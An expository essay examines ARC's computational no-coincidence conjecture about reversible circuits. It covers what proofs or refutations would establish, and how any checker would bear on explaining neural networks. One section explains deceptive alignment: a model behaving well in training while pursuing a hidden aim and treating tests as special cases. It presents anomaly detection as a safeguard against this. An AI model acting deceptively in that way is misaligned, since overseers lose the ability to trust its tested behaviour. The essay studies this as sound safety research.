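# What a proof of a no-coincidence conjecture would and would not establish for AI alignment

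## What does the no-coincidence conjecture say?

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science about circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logical operations that turn input bits into output bits. Roughly, it says that whenever a circuit has a property far too improbable to hold by chance, the property has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly. The conjecture comes from *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. ARC's researchers say that their whole plan depends partly on their belief in the conjecture. They aim to explain why neural networks behave as they do and to use the explanations to detect dangerous models.

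The no-coincidence conjecture makes a narrower claim than its name suggests, and what a proof would imply for AI safety depends on that exact claim.

### Coincidences and reasons

The idea behind the conjecture is informal. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asked why mathematicians are so confident of things that nobody has proved. One of his examples is the belief that π is normal, meaning that every digit appears a tenth of the time in its decimal expansion, every pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on. Nobody has come close to proving this. Nobody has even ruled out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

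Gowers defends the belief by arguing that if the digits of π were biased, there would have to be a reason, and nearly every reason he can imagine would make the bias visible within the first million digits. Computers have calculated trillions of digits, and no pattern has appeared. His claim that a bias would need a reason rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that anything in mathematics that looks like an "outrageous coincidence" has a reason behind it.

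The principle allows astonishing coincidences if they can be explained. The number e raised to the power π√163 equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Without an explanation, this would look like a roughly one-in-a-trillion fluke. Number theory explains it with a series for the number whose first two terms, 640320³ and 744, are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are all tiny.

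A reason in this sense can fall short of a proof. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias, the observation that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand why this should be so, but their only proof assumes strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers defends his principle by pointing to long mathematical experience and does not derive it. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger listed the belief that every coincidence has a reason among his profession's unprovable articles of faith.

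In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) gave ARC's partial account of what a reason can look like if it need not be a proof. They studied heuristic arguments, which use ordinary deduction except for one kind of guess, called the presumption of independence. When nothing is known about how two quantities are related, one assumes they are unrelated and multiplies.

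Twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13, show how this works. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, so there are probably infinitely many twin primes. But the same reasoning predicts infinitely many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, when in fact one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, the known corrections only raise the estimate by about 30%, but without a proof nobody can rule out a further consideration that overturns it.

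Christiano and his co-authors wanted a program that could evaluate such arguments. An ordinary proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a statement and any number of heuristic arguments, and always return a best guess, which further arguments could change. They listed properties that a sensible estimator should have, but knew of no estimator that had all of them.

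They proposed practising on circuits. In one small example with three input bits, treating every gate as independent gives a 30/64 chance that the output is 1. The true probability is 1/4, because two of the gates share an input and so tend to agree. The initial estimate assumes independence, and is revised when someone points out structure in the circuit that changes it. ARC's conjecture uses the same approach.

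### The statement

The circuits in the conjecture are reversible. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) defines a reversible circuit as one with as many outputs as inputs, in which every gate acts on a few bits and permutes their possible values. Different inputs therefore always give different outputs. Gowers studied random circuits of this type in 1996, long before he wrote about coincidences.

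A reversible circuit C on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a checker V, a single algorithm that reads a circuit C and an explanation string π, then accepts or rejects in polynomial time. This means the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the size of what V reads. V must satisfy two conditions.

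- Completeness: for every circuit C that has P, there is some string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- Soundness: for 99% of random reversible circuits, no string makes V accept.

Each condition is trivial to meet without the other, since an algorithm that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. The same V must work for circuits of every size, but π can be different for each circuit. ARC calls π an "advice string", which already means something else in complexity theory.

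This unusual choice of circuit and property was ARC's third attempt. The first used ordinary circuits with one output bit, and the supposed coincidence was that the output is 1 on every input. This had two problems. Many natural kinds of random circuit compute a constant function anyway, so there is nothing surprising to explain. A checker could also do well without any explanation, by trying a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. ARC then tried circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, since an input that gives all zeros may be too rare to find, but the first problem remained. Random reversible circuits seem to avoid this problem because they behave much more like random functions. ARC is not committed to the details, and would revise the statement if someone found a clever sampling method that made it trivial.

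### How improbable is property P?

Let n = 10. The circuit then has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of its inputs end in ten zeros. Pretend that the circuit shuffles all the 30-bit strings at random. Each of those inputs has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of landing on an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such hits is 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 1,024. Property P requires that there be none. Treating the inputs as independent and multiplying the chances of a miss gives

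(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

For general n the figure is roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

A coincidence with odds this small is still not outrageous if there are enough opportunities for it. As a concrete distribution, ARC suggests circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 permutations of the values of three bits. At n = 10 that means 1,000 gates and more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ different circuits, so a great many of them should have P by chance. As n grows, however, the shrinking odds quickly outweigh the growing number of circuits, because 2ⁿ outgrows every power of n. At n = 17 there are at most about 10⁴¹⁸⁰⁰ circuits of this kind, and the odds for each are about 10⁻⁵⁶⁹⁰⁰. At that size and above, we should not expect even one circuit to have P by chance.

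Yet circuits with P exist at every size. The simplest applies a NOT gate to each of its 3n bits, so an input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n ones. The reason this circuit has P is easy to see, so it is not a coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has it for a reason that fits into a short string, even if that reason is much harder to see.

The estimate treats a random reversible circuit as if it were a random shuffle, which is partly conjecture. Cryptographers suspect that such circuits are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no efficient algorithm that can only query the circuit could tell it from a true random shuffle, and He and O'Donnell discuss the evidence. The proven results are more limited. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for certain fixed layouts of random gates, the outputs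 on any k inputs chosen beforehand are jointly very close to k random distinct strings. The necessary depth grows with k, so a circuit of polynomial size cannot achieve this for anywhere near the 2²ⁿ inputs that P involves.

But k = 2 is already enough to make P rare. If any two outputs are nearly independent, then at n = 10 the number of hits has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 32. Zero hits lies 32 standard deviations below the mean, and Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on large deviations, caps the probability of that at 1/32², or about 0.1%. The cap halves each time n grows by one. It is nowhere near 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, but it leaves room inside the 1% of random circuits on which the conjecture lets V accept something. (ARC's own distribution wires the gates at random instead of using a fixed layout. ARC expects the choice not to matter much, as long as the circuits are deep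 enough.)

### Certificates, refutations and the missing 1%

Two classes of yes-or-no problems, NP and coNP, help to explain the conjecture. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, the problem of whether a large number has a factor between 1 and some limit is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed factor by division. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. The problem of whether two reversible circuits always give the same output is in coNP, because a single input on which they differ proves that the answer is "no". *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020) proves that this problem is also as hard as any in coNP.

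A certificate can be easy to check but still hard to find. Gowers remarks that he would recognise his telephone on sight, but that does not make it easy to find.

The problem of deciding whether a circuit has P is also in coNP, because a single input ending in n zeros whose output ends in n zeros proves that the circuit lacks P. A short certificate that a circuit has P is much harder to imagine, since P is a claim about 2²ⁿ inputs.

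ARC shows in a footnote that deciding P is as hard as anything in coNP, though the argument contains a slip. It starts from circuit satisfiability, the standard hard NP problem of deciding whether a circuit C with n input bits and one output bit outputs 1 on some input. From C, ARC constructs a reversible circuit C′ on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C′ changes nothing if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. Running C′ twice restores the input, so it is reversible. ARC concludes that C′ has P if and only if C is satisfiable.

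C′ has property P exactly when C is *un*satisfiable. P concerns only inputs in which z is all zeros. If some x makes C output 1, then C′ sends (x, y, 00…0) to itself, so an input ending in n zeros goes to an output ending in n zeros, and P fails. If no x makes C output 1, then C′ always flips z, so every input ending in n zeros goes to an output ending in n ones, and P holds.

The slip doesn't affect ARC's claim. Unsatisfiability is the standard coNP-hard problem, so the corrected argument proves what ARC asserts in the main text. The footnote as written would have shown NP-hardness instead.

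ARC describes C′ as a function but does not build it from reversible gates. Reversible computation usually needs spare bits, set to 0 at the start, to hold intermediate results. *Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) describes the usual conversion, whose overhead grows in proportion to the number of gates. P concerns only inputs whose last block is all zeros, so a sufficiently long last block can provide the spare bits. The circuit uses them to compute C(x), flips one remaining bit in the block if C(x) = 0, and then undoes the intermediate work.

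If soundness were perfect, no circuit lacking P would have an accepted string. (Requiring that literally 100% of random circuits have no accepted string would contradict completeness, because the circuit of NOT gates must have one.) An accepted π would then prove that the circuit has P. Since every problem in coNP can be translated into a question about P, every problem in coNP would have short certificates for "yes", so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then short certificates for P exist and V need only check them. Most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, as do ARC's researchers.

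Requiring 99% instead of 100% makes V's task much easier. With the help of π, V only has to recognise some structure that could produce P and that random circuits almost never have, rather than establish that the circuit has P. ARC can therefore believe the conjecture while disbelieving NP = coNP. According to ARC's researchers, many theoretical computer scientists expect even the weaker 99% version to be false, and ARC doubts that it can be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, even if it is true.

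### Why an AI safety group cares

A trained neural network also has a property that would be a wild coincidence in one with random weights. It achieves low loss, which means that it predicts its training data well. ARC wants to explain this property, in GPT-4 for example, in terms of the network's internal structure. It expects such an explanation to exist because it applies Gowers's principle to networks. Other researchers ARC consulted were divided about the principle, which is hard to argue over because it is informal. The conjecture gives both sides a statement that could turn out false. If it did, ARC says, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

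In ARC's sense of "explainable", the explanation is for an algorithm to use, and people need not be able to understand it. ARC does not think it is safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will make sense to humans. One intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that looks good but was produced by a different mechanism from the one that explains the model's behaviour in training. Another is estimating the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. These uses require an explanation of the whole network, whereas much other interpretability research explains only parts.

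Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true and an accurate checker exists, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and one should expect to find them inside AI models. They consider random reversible circuits a toy model and propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks, but take no position on whether that version is true.

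Such explanations are attractive because of the danger of deceptive alignment. A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because doing so serves some aim of its own, which it would pursue differently if it believed that nobody was watching. Ordinary testing does little to rule this out. A million clean test runs support, at 95% confidence, the conclusion that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but only for situations like those in the tests, and a deceptive model, by definition, may treat tests as a special case. A developer would like a guarantee, meaning a justified upper bound on how often the model behaves deceptively and harmfully in deployment. The bound need not be zero, but it has to hold even in circumstances that nobody tested.

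Four claims are easy to confuse when arguing from the conjecture to such a bound. The first is that explanations exist, and the conjecture covers this only for property P in reversible circuits. The second is that someone can find them. Under the conjecture, a string π exists for each circuit with P, but the conjecture gives no method for producing it. The third is that explanations of this kind exist for trained networks, which are neither random nor reversible and whose interesting property is low loss. The fourth is that a complete explanation of why a network does well on its training data would reveal whether the good behaviour is a means to something else. Even if the conjecture were proved, any of the last three claims could be false.

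## What kinds of proof are possible, and what would each settle?

The conjecture is that a certain algorithm exists. Mathematicians can prove claims of that form in very different ways, and some proofs would be much more useful to an AI safety researcher than others.

### A checker, or only the knowledge that there is one

The most useful proof would give the checker V as a program and show that it meets both conditions. Anyone could then run V on a circuit and a candidate explanation string. ARC compares such a V to a proof checker whose input strings are heuristic arguments instead of proofs, and regards finding such a V as a step towards the formal theory of heuristic arguments that Christiano and his co-authors wanted.

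A non-constructive proof would establish only that some program V meets both conditions, without identifying it, perhaps by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that every program fails. Robertson and Seymour's theory of graph minors, for example, guarantees a fast test for every property of graphs that survives deleting and contracting edges and deleting vertices. For many of these properties, nobody knows the test because nobody knows the finite list of forbidden graphs it has to look for. Similarly, after a non-constructive proof of the conjecture, we would know that V appears in a list of all programs ordered by length, but no finite number of trials could identify it, because both conditions concern circuits of every size.

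The loss matters a great deal to anyone who wants to check a model, but little to a philosopher, since Gowers's principle requires only that a reason exists. ARC thinks it is realistic to find a specific V that probably satisfies the conjecture, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. For ARC's purposes, that program would be more useful than a non-constructive proof.

### A proof through NP = coNP

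A proof that NP = coNP would establish the conjecture, with a V that never accepts a circuit lacking P. It would also apply well beyond reversible circuits. For example, the claim that no input of a given length makes a particular network produce a forbidden output is a coNP claim if a computer can quickly run the network and recognise the output. If NP = coNP, every such claim that is true has a short certificate.

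Yet such a proof would teach us nothing about coincidences, because every true coNP claim would have a certificate, whether or not the claim is surprising, and the argument would not depend on how improbable P is.

Hardly anyone expects NP to equal coNP, but the implication also means that refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP. This would also prove that P ≠ NP and so settle the most famous open problem in computer science. (Here P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, not property P.) Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist and independent AI alignment researcher, is inclined to think that the conjecture is false, but concludes from this implication that proving it false should be rather hard.

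A second obstacle for a refuter is that proving that an infinite family of circuits all have P can give each circuit a short explanation. V could have a mode in which it accepts any valid formal proof that the circuit has P. If one general proof covers the whole family, then that proof, plus a short calculation showing that the circuit belongs to the family, is a short explanation. This would block the natural plan of describing such a family, proving that its circuits all have P, and showing that they have no short explanations. A refutation would have to show that every checker fails somewhere without producing such a family. ARC's researchers accept that this is possible.

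### Proofs that exploit the wording

Taken literally, the published statement is false at n = 1. In the distribution that ARC suggests, a circuit on three bits is a single gate, chosen uniformly at random from the 40,320 permutations of three-bit strings. The circuit has P if it sends the four inputs that end in 0 to the four outputs that end in 1. This is true of 4! × 4! = 576 permutations, or about 1.4%. Completeness requires V to accept a string for every circuit that has P, but soundness allows V to accept a string for at most 1% of circuits.

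The conjecture is about large circuits, so adding "for all sufficiently large n" repairs it, and this is not a serious refutation. But the example shows that whether a formal statement is true can depend on a detail that is irrelevant to the idea behind it.

A detail can also make the statement true. ARC's example of a reversible gate is the Toffoli gate, which *The Classification of Reversible Bit Operations* (2015) defines as flipping the third of three bits if and only if the first two are both 1. A Toffoli gate flips nothing when every bit is 0, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends the all-zeros input to itself. The input and output then both end in n zeros, so no such circuit has P. Completeness therefore holds automatically, and a V that rejects everything satisfies the conjecture.

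ARC's own distribution avoids this problem because it includes gates that change 000 to something else. These gates are easy to overlook, though. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson described the random circuits in passing as "say, circuits of Toffoli gates". A proof that relied on an accident of this kind would show only that ARC needed to restate the conjecture.

### Triangles, polygons and permanents

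A proof can also be disappointing even if it doesn't rely on an accident, as ARC found with a version of the principle it tried before turning to circuits.

The earlier version concerned the number of triangles in a random graph, where a graph is a collection of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The graph has three groups of n vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, the probability is about 1 in 100, and the graph has about three million edges and about a million triangles. The standard deviation of the number of triangles is roughly 2,000. Both the mean and the variance of this number grow like n^1.5.

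ARC counted a number of triangles as an outrageous coincidence if it was at least of order n^(1.75+ε), for some fixed ε > 0. For large n, such a number is more than n standard deviations above the mean. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, a count this high would be so improbable that, even with 2^(3n²) possible graphs, we should not expect a single large graph to reach it by chance.

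In the corresponding no-coincidence statement, the checker's running time is proportional to the number of edges, because with arbitrary polynomial time it could count the triangles. For every large graph with an outrageous number of triangles, the checker must accept some short string, and for nearly all random graphs it must accept none.

This statement is true, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a graph with n = 10,000 has n^1.75, or ten million, triangles. Each triangle uses one of the 10,000 vertices in the first group, so at least one of those vertices belongs to 1,000 or more triangles. In a random graph, a vertex typically belongs to about 100, and almost certainly none comes close to 1,000. The string therefore only has to identify a vertex that belongs to at least 1,000 triangles. The checker marks that vertex's neighbours, then goes through the list of edges and counts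 those that join two neighbours.

ARC found this reason uninteresting and attributed that to the setting not being rich enough. Surplus triangles must be concentrated somewhere in the graph, and the explanation consists of identifying where. The argument also works for much smaller surpluses, such as n^1.6 triangles in a large enough graph, so it does not require an outrageous coincidence.

In informal notes on the principle, a writer with the username awestover objected that the checker barely needs the string, because a program can count the triangles at each vertex. This takes about n² steps, whereas the graph has only about n^1.5 edges. At n = 10,000, the string makes the check about 30 times faster, a modest saving. A better objection in the notes is that a surplus of triangles has an ordinary certificate, because one can show the triangles, whereas property P offers nothing comparable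 to show.

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the triangle result to polygons with more sides, in graphs whose vertices are divided into groups arranged in a ring. The number of polygons equals the trace of a product of matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring groups. If that number is far larger than expected by chance, at least one of the matrices must stretch some vector much further than a random matrix would, and that vector can serve as the explanation.

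They also extended it to permanents. The permanent of a matrix is like its determinant but without the minus signs, and computing it exactly is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The setting was still not rich enough, so a no-coincidence principle about a hard-to-compute quantity is not necessarily interesting.

### Can anyone prove the conjecture if it is true?

ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that they can neither prove nor disprove it. A proof would have to show that no circuit of any size has P by luck. By the figures in the previous section, the expected number of such circuits is at most about 10⁻¹⁵¹⁰⁰ at n = 17 and shrinks rapidly as n grows. But it never reaches zero, and ARC does not expect the axioms to rule out the remaining possibility.

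An independence result could still show that a particular V works. Suppose we specify V and polynomial limits on its running time and on the length of the strings. If V fails, it fails at some definite size, and a long enough brute-force computation would expose the failure, giving a disproof in ZFC. So if ZFC cannot disprove the claim that V works, then V works. This argument does not extend to the conjecture as a whole, which claims only that some V works. Disproving it requires showing that infinitely many checkers fail, and no single computation can do that.

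Mathematicians often prove results that depend on an unproved assumption, as they did for Chebyshev's bias. A proof of the conjecture from a standard assumption in cryptography would be about as trustworthy as that assumption. If the proof came with an explicit V, people could use V before anyone had proved the assumption. But if ARC is right about why the conjecture is hard to prove, the missing assumption is that no large circuit has P by luck, which is very nearly the no-coincidence principle. A proof from that assumption would still have to derive a working V, which might be hard and valuable, but it would not persuade anyone who already doubted the principle.

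ARC also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. Given this and ARC's view on independence, an outright proof would be evidence that the statement failed to capture what ARC intended. There is probably no proof if the conjecture is true for the reason ARC has in mind, but there may well be one if it is true because of a loophole or because the setting is too simple.

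To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the conjecture is true, with an 80% chance that it is true for the intended reason and a 20% chance that it is true for an unsatisfying one. Suppose also that somebody finds a proof in 5% of the first cases and 50% of the second. There is then a 4% chance that the conjecture is true for the intended reason and gets proved, and a 10% chance that it is true for an unsatisfying reason and gets proved. Once a proof appears, the probability that the reason is unsatisfying rises from 20% to 71%.

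Most of that shift comes from the 5%, which reflects only ARC's expectation that luck is impossible to exclude. Replacing the 5% with 25% lowers the 71% to 33%. The triangle theorem does exclude luck at every sufficiently large size, using ordinary mathematics. It shows that every large graph with an outrageous number of triangles has an overloaded vertex. Proofs of this type are therefore possible, though so far they have appeared only in settings that ARC considered too simple. The inference would predict this pattern, but three closely related cases are weak evidence.

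The inference matters only until somebody reads the proof. Readers could check whether the accepted strings point to structure in the circuit. They could also try the argument on a slightly different property or another set of gates, where a proof that depended on a loophole would fail. But a non-constructive proof would give them no strings to examine, so the suspicion of a loophole might last.

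### From 99% towards 100%

Even a fully satisfying proof would allow V to accept strings for 1% of random circuits. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, and one ARC researcher suspects that an exponentially small error rate would also work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) investigates how far the rate can be reduced.

A slightly weaker version of the conjecture requires soundness only for circuits that lack P. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, considers the two versions equivalent if the proportion of random circuits with P tends to zero. If that proportion did not tend to zero, he says, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

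A circuit is a false positive if it lacks P but V accepts some string for it. Every false positive has a short certificate, which consists of the accepted string and an input showing that P fails. Deciding whether a circuit is a false positive is therefore in NP. Since deciding P is as hard as anything in coNP, some fast translation turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.

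De Bona's new checker requires two strings, one that V accepts for C and one that V accepts for f(C). If C has P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) also has P. Both strings then exist, and the new checker is still complete. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P, and the new checker rejects C unless V also wrongly accepts a string for f(C).

If f(C) were a random circuit without P, V would make that second mistake at most about 1% of the time. But the translation produces circuits of a special kind, and V might be wrong about all of them. De Bona therefore has to assume that one can always choose the translation so that V is right about at least a fixed fraction δ of the translated circuits that lack P. He calls this assumption Reduction-Regularity. Each round then multiplies the false-positive rate by at most 1 − δ, and enough rounds bring it below any chosen level.

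Repeated translation may greatly increase the running time. If δ is 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to get from 1% to one in a million. If each translation took time proportional to the square of the circuit's size, De Bona's upper bound on the running time would still be polynomial, but its exponent would be 2⁸⁸ times larger. Only linear-time translations would avoid this growth in the exponent.

Hilton found the amplified version plausible as long as the resources required could grow exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the false-positive rate. He said an unconditional proof of it would not significantly reduce his confidence in the principle. De Bona mentioned a stronger assumption under which the resources required might grow only in proportion to log(1/ε), if the translations also required the same resources in every round, which he admitted was optimistic.

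ARC's researchers replied that this would prove too much. At n = 17, for example, an ε just below 10⁻⁴¹⁸⁰⁰ leaves too few circuits for even one false positive, but log(1/ε) is still under 100,000. A checker that never erred would therefore be feasible, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. They doubted that anyone could establish that equivalence so easily, and one of them did not see why even the original assumption should hold.

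### Do surprising facts need reasons?

Some critics expect the conjecture to fail because they think mathematics is full of brute facts, which are true for no reason. In a discussion of ARC's proposal, one critic pointed to patterns that hold for a very long time and then break. In a well-known example, the number of primes up to x is below a standard estimate for every x that anyone has checked, but Littlewood proved that it eventually exceeds the estimate. The critic also cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that some statements have only astronomically long proofs in one system of axioms but short proofs in a stronger one. The critic argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if every surprising pattern had a proof of reasonable length.

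Hilton's answer is that the conjecture has no proof system built into it, so V can accept a reason that is not a proof.

ARC's circuit C′, from the hardness argument in the previous section, shows how much difference this makes. Let C(x) = 1 if x encodes a proof in ZFC that 0 = 1. Then C′ has P exactly when no x encodes such a proof. A proof checker would need a proof of this, but V does not. The wiring of C′ shows that two of its three blocks of bits pass through unchanged, which practically never happens in a random circuit, so V can accept a string that points to those blocks. V will also accept similar circuits that lack P, but soundness allows this because they are so rare among random circuits.

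The critic still objected that any system of heuristic reasoning also has limits, and so will have its own Gödel statements. The critic also favoured Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, according to which the only way to find out what many simple processes do is to run them. On this view, most true mathematical statements have no better explanation than the fact that someone checked them.

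ARC replied with a counting argument. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and about ten of them will occur without needing a reason. Similarly, a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that follows a simple rule) may stop after exactly 100 steps for no reason. This doesn't threaten the conjecture, because there are so many automata that some were bound to do so. Property P at large n is different, because it is so unlikely that we would not expect any circuit to have it by chance, even given how many circuits there are.

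*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) distinguishes coincidences, which are unexpected on broadly probabilistic grounds, from miracles, which are facts that defy our general expectations of how the world works. Gowers has a principle about each, but ARC's conjecture formalises only the one about coincidences. A pattern that breaks after a very long run is arguably closer to a miracle.

A counting argument addresses most of the critic's examples, but not Aaronson's suspicion that when a random-looking network has a wildly improbable property, the default may be that it does so for "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Such a reason exists but does not fit into a short string that a fast checker can use. ARC reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones with P had very obvious structure. This is evidence against Aaronson's suspicion, but it is only mildly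 reassuring, since structure that is obvious in a small circuit might be well hidden in a large one.

A proof with a checker that recognises structure would settle the dispute for property P in reversible circuits, against both the critic and Aaronson. It would leave open whether brute facts exist elsewhere in mathematics or in neural networks. A refutation would not fully vindicate the critic, because it would concern only short explanations. Every circuit with P has a long explanation, the complete list of its outputs on the 2²ⁿ relevant inputs.

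### Where the conjecture stands

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had stopped working on it directly some time before publishing it in 2025. Dunbar and Aaronson proposed the main reformulation since then, a version for neural networks, in October 2025, and Aaronson said that they had not managed to answer the original question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes ARC's agenda as now centred on the matching sampling principle, a later conjecture about whether one can estimate a network's behaviour from its structure at least as well as by random sampling.

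Open problems can now be settled suddenly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal AI model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The no-coincidence conjecture cannot be settled in quite the same way, because no single circuit would refute it.

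## What does an accepted explanation show, and does it carry over to neural networks?

Suppose somebody has proved the conjecture and written down a working checker V. If V accepts a string for some circuit, that does not establish that the circuit has property P. Soundness limits how many random circuits V accepts, but not what fraction of the accepted circuits lack P. ARC acknowledges this in a footnote, where a string counts as valid if it gives "compelling evidence" that P may be true.

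### Accepted circuits that lack P

ARC's example is a reversible circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Call an input a hit if it ends in n zeros and its output does too, so that P means no hits. At n = 10, the scrambled part has 20 bits, and 1,024 of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of being a hit. The chance that they all miss is

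(1 − 1/1024)^1024 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

For a circuit that scrambles all 30 bits, the same kind of estimate gave about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The average number of hits is 1,024 in both cases. But when the first ten bits pass straight through, they don't affect whether an input is a hit, so hits come in blocks of 1,024. There is one block on average, and quite often none.

Completeness requires V to accept some string for every circuit in the lucky 37%. The other 63% have the same untouched bits and the same kind of scrambling. An event with a 37% chance is not a coincidence when it happens, so even someone who firmly believes Gowers's principle should not expect anything to distinguish the lucky circuits. V can hardly accept them without also accepting the rest, and ARC calls errors of this kind inevitable.

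The chance that P holds depends on how many bits the circuit leaves untouched. It is about 88% with n + 3 untouched bits and about 1 in 3,000 with n − 3. There are so many circuits with n − 3 untouched bits that plenty have P by luck. V has to accept those, and for each one it presumably also accepts thousands that lack P. So when V accepts a string that points to untouched bits, P could be nearly certain or very unlikely.

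The heuristic estimator that Christiano and his co-authors wanted would return a number, something like 0.37 for ARC's example, which would be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. But the conjecture does not guarantee that such an estimator exists.

If V accepts no string for a circuit, the circuit lacks P, because completeness has no exceptions. But this is an awkward way to establish that P fails, since a single hit proves the same thing.

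### How much does acceptance raise the odds?

For random circuits, the effect of acceptance is easy to calculate. Every circuit with P has an accepted string, so the circuits with P are a subset of the circuits with an accepted string. Therefore

Pr(P given acceptance) = Pr(P) / Pr(acceptance),

where "acceptance" means that V accepts at least one string for the circuit.

Let n = 50, and suppose V accepts a string for 1% of random circuits. If the outputs on any two inputs are nearly independent, then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that a random circuit has P is at most about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even if the probability is that high, acceptance raises it only a hundredfold, to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 11 trillion. Nearly every random circuit that V accepts therefore lacks P.

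Acceptance makes P more likely than not only if V accepts fewer than two circuits for every one that has P. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives a way to reduce the false positive rate, if its extra assumption holds. With a δ of 0.1, as in the earlier example, reducing the rate from 1% to 2⁻⁵⁰ would take 286 rounds.

Acceptance would be strong evidence that a circuit has P only if the error rate shrank at least as fast as the proportion of random circuits with P, which ARC guesses is exponentially small. One ARC researcher suspects that an exponentially small error rate would also work, but that rate could still shrink more slowly than the proportion.

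The formula holds for circuits from any source, but soundness limits its denominator only for circuits drawn at random. For example, if the circuits all leave their first n bits unchanged, V may accept every one of them, in which case its acceptance leaves the probability of P unchanged at 37%. Soundness doesn't limit the denominator for neural networks either, because they aren't drawn at random.

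### A checker that accepts every network

A natural way to apply the theorem to a network is to translate a question about the network into a question about P. Suppose we want to know whether any input of a given length makes the network produce a forbidden output. A compiler could use ARC's construction from the hardness argument to translate this question into a circuit that has P exactly when no such input exists.

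By completeness, V accepts some string for every network that passes this test. The conjecture also allows V to accept strings for networks that fail the test. Any valid checker with a little slack can be modified to accept every compiled network and still satisfy the conjecture.

The compiler needs only a few kinds of gate, say 20 of the 40,320 possible three-bit gates. A random circuit from ARC's distribution at n = 17 has 4,913 gates, of roughly 4,600 different kinds. The chance that all its gates are among those 20 kinds is about 10⁻¹⁶²⁰⁰, and it falls as n grows.

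Now alter V as follows. The new checker begins by looking at the gates. If they all belong to the 20 kinds, it accepts, whatever the string. Otherwise it runs V as before. The new checker accepts everything that V accepted, so it is still complete. The proportion of random circuits with an accepted string rises by at most 10⁻¹⁶²⁰⁰, so it is still sound unless V was already almost exactly at the 1% limit. (Even that exception disappears if one takes ARC's suggested distribution literally. Those random circuits have exactly n² layers, so a compiler can add layers that do nothing until its circuits have some other number.)

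The altered checker satisfies the conjecture but is useless for comparing networks, so satisfying the conjecture does not guarantee that a checker can distinguish one trained network from another.

Even a quite natural checker could behave this way. To explain why 99% is so much easier than 100%, Hilton suggested that V could first compare the proportions of different gates in a circuit with those in a random circuit. If they differed too much, V could flag the circuit as "possibly structured" without checking anything else. Such a checker would flag every compiled network at this first step.

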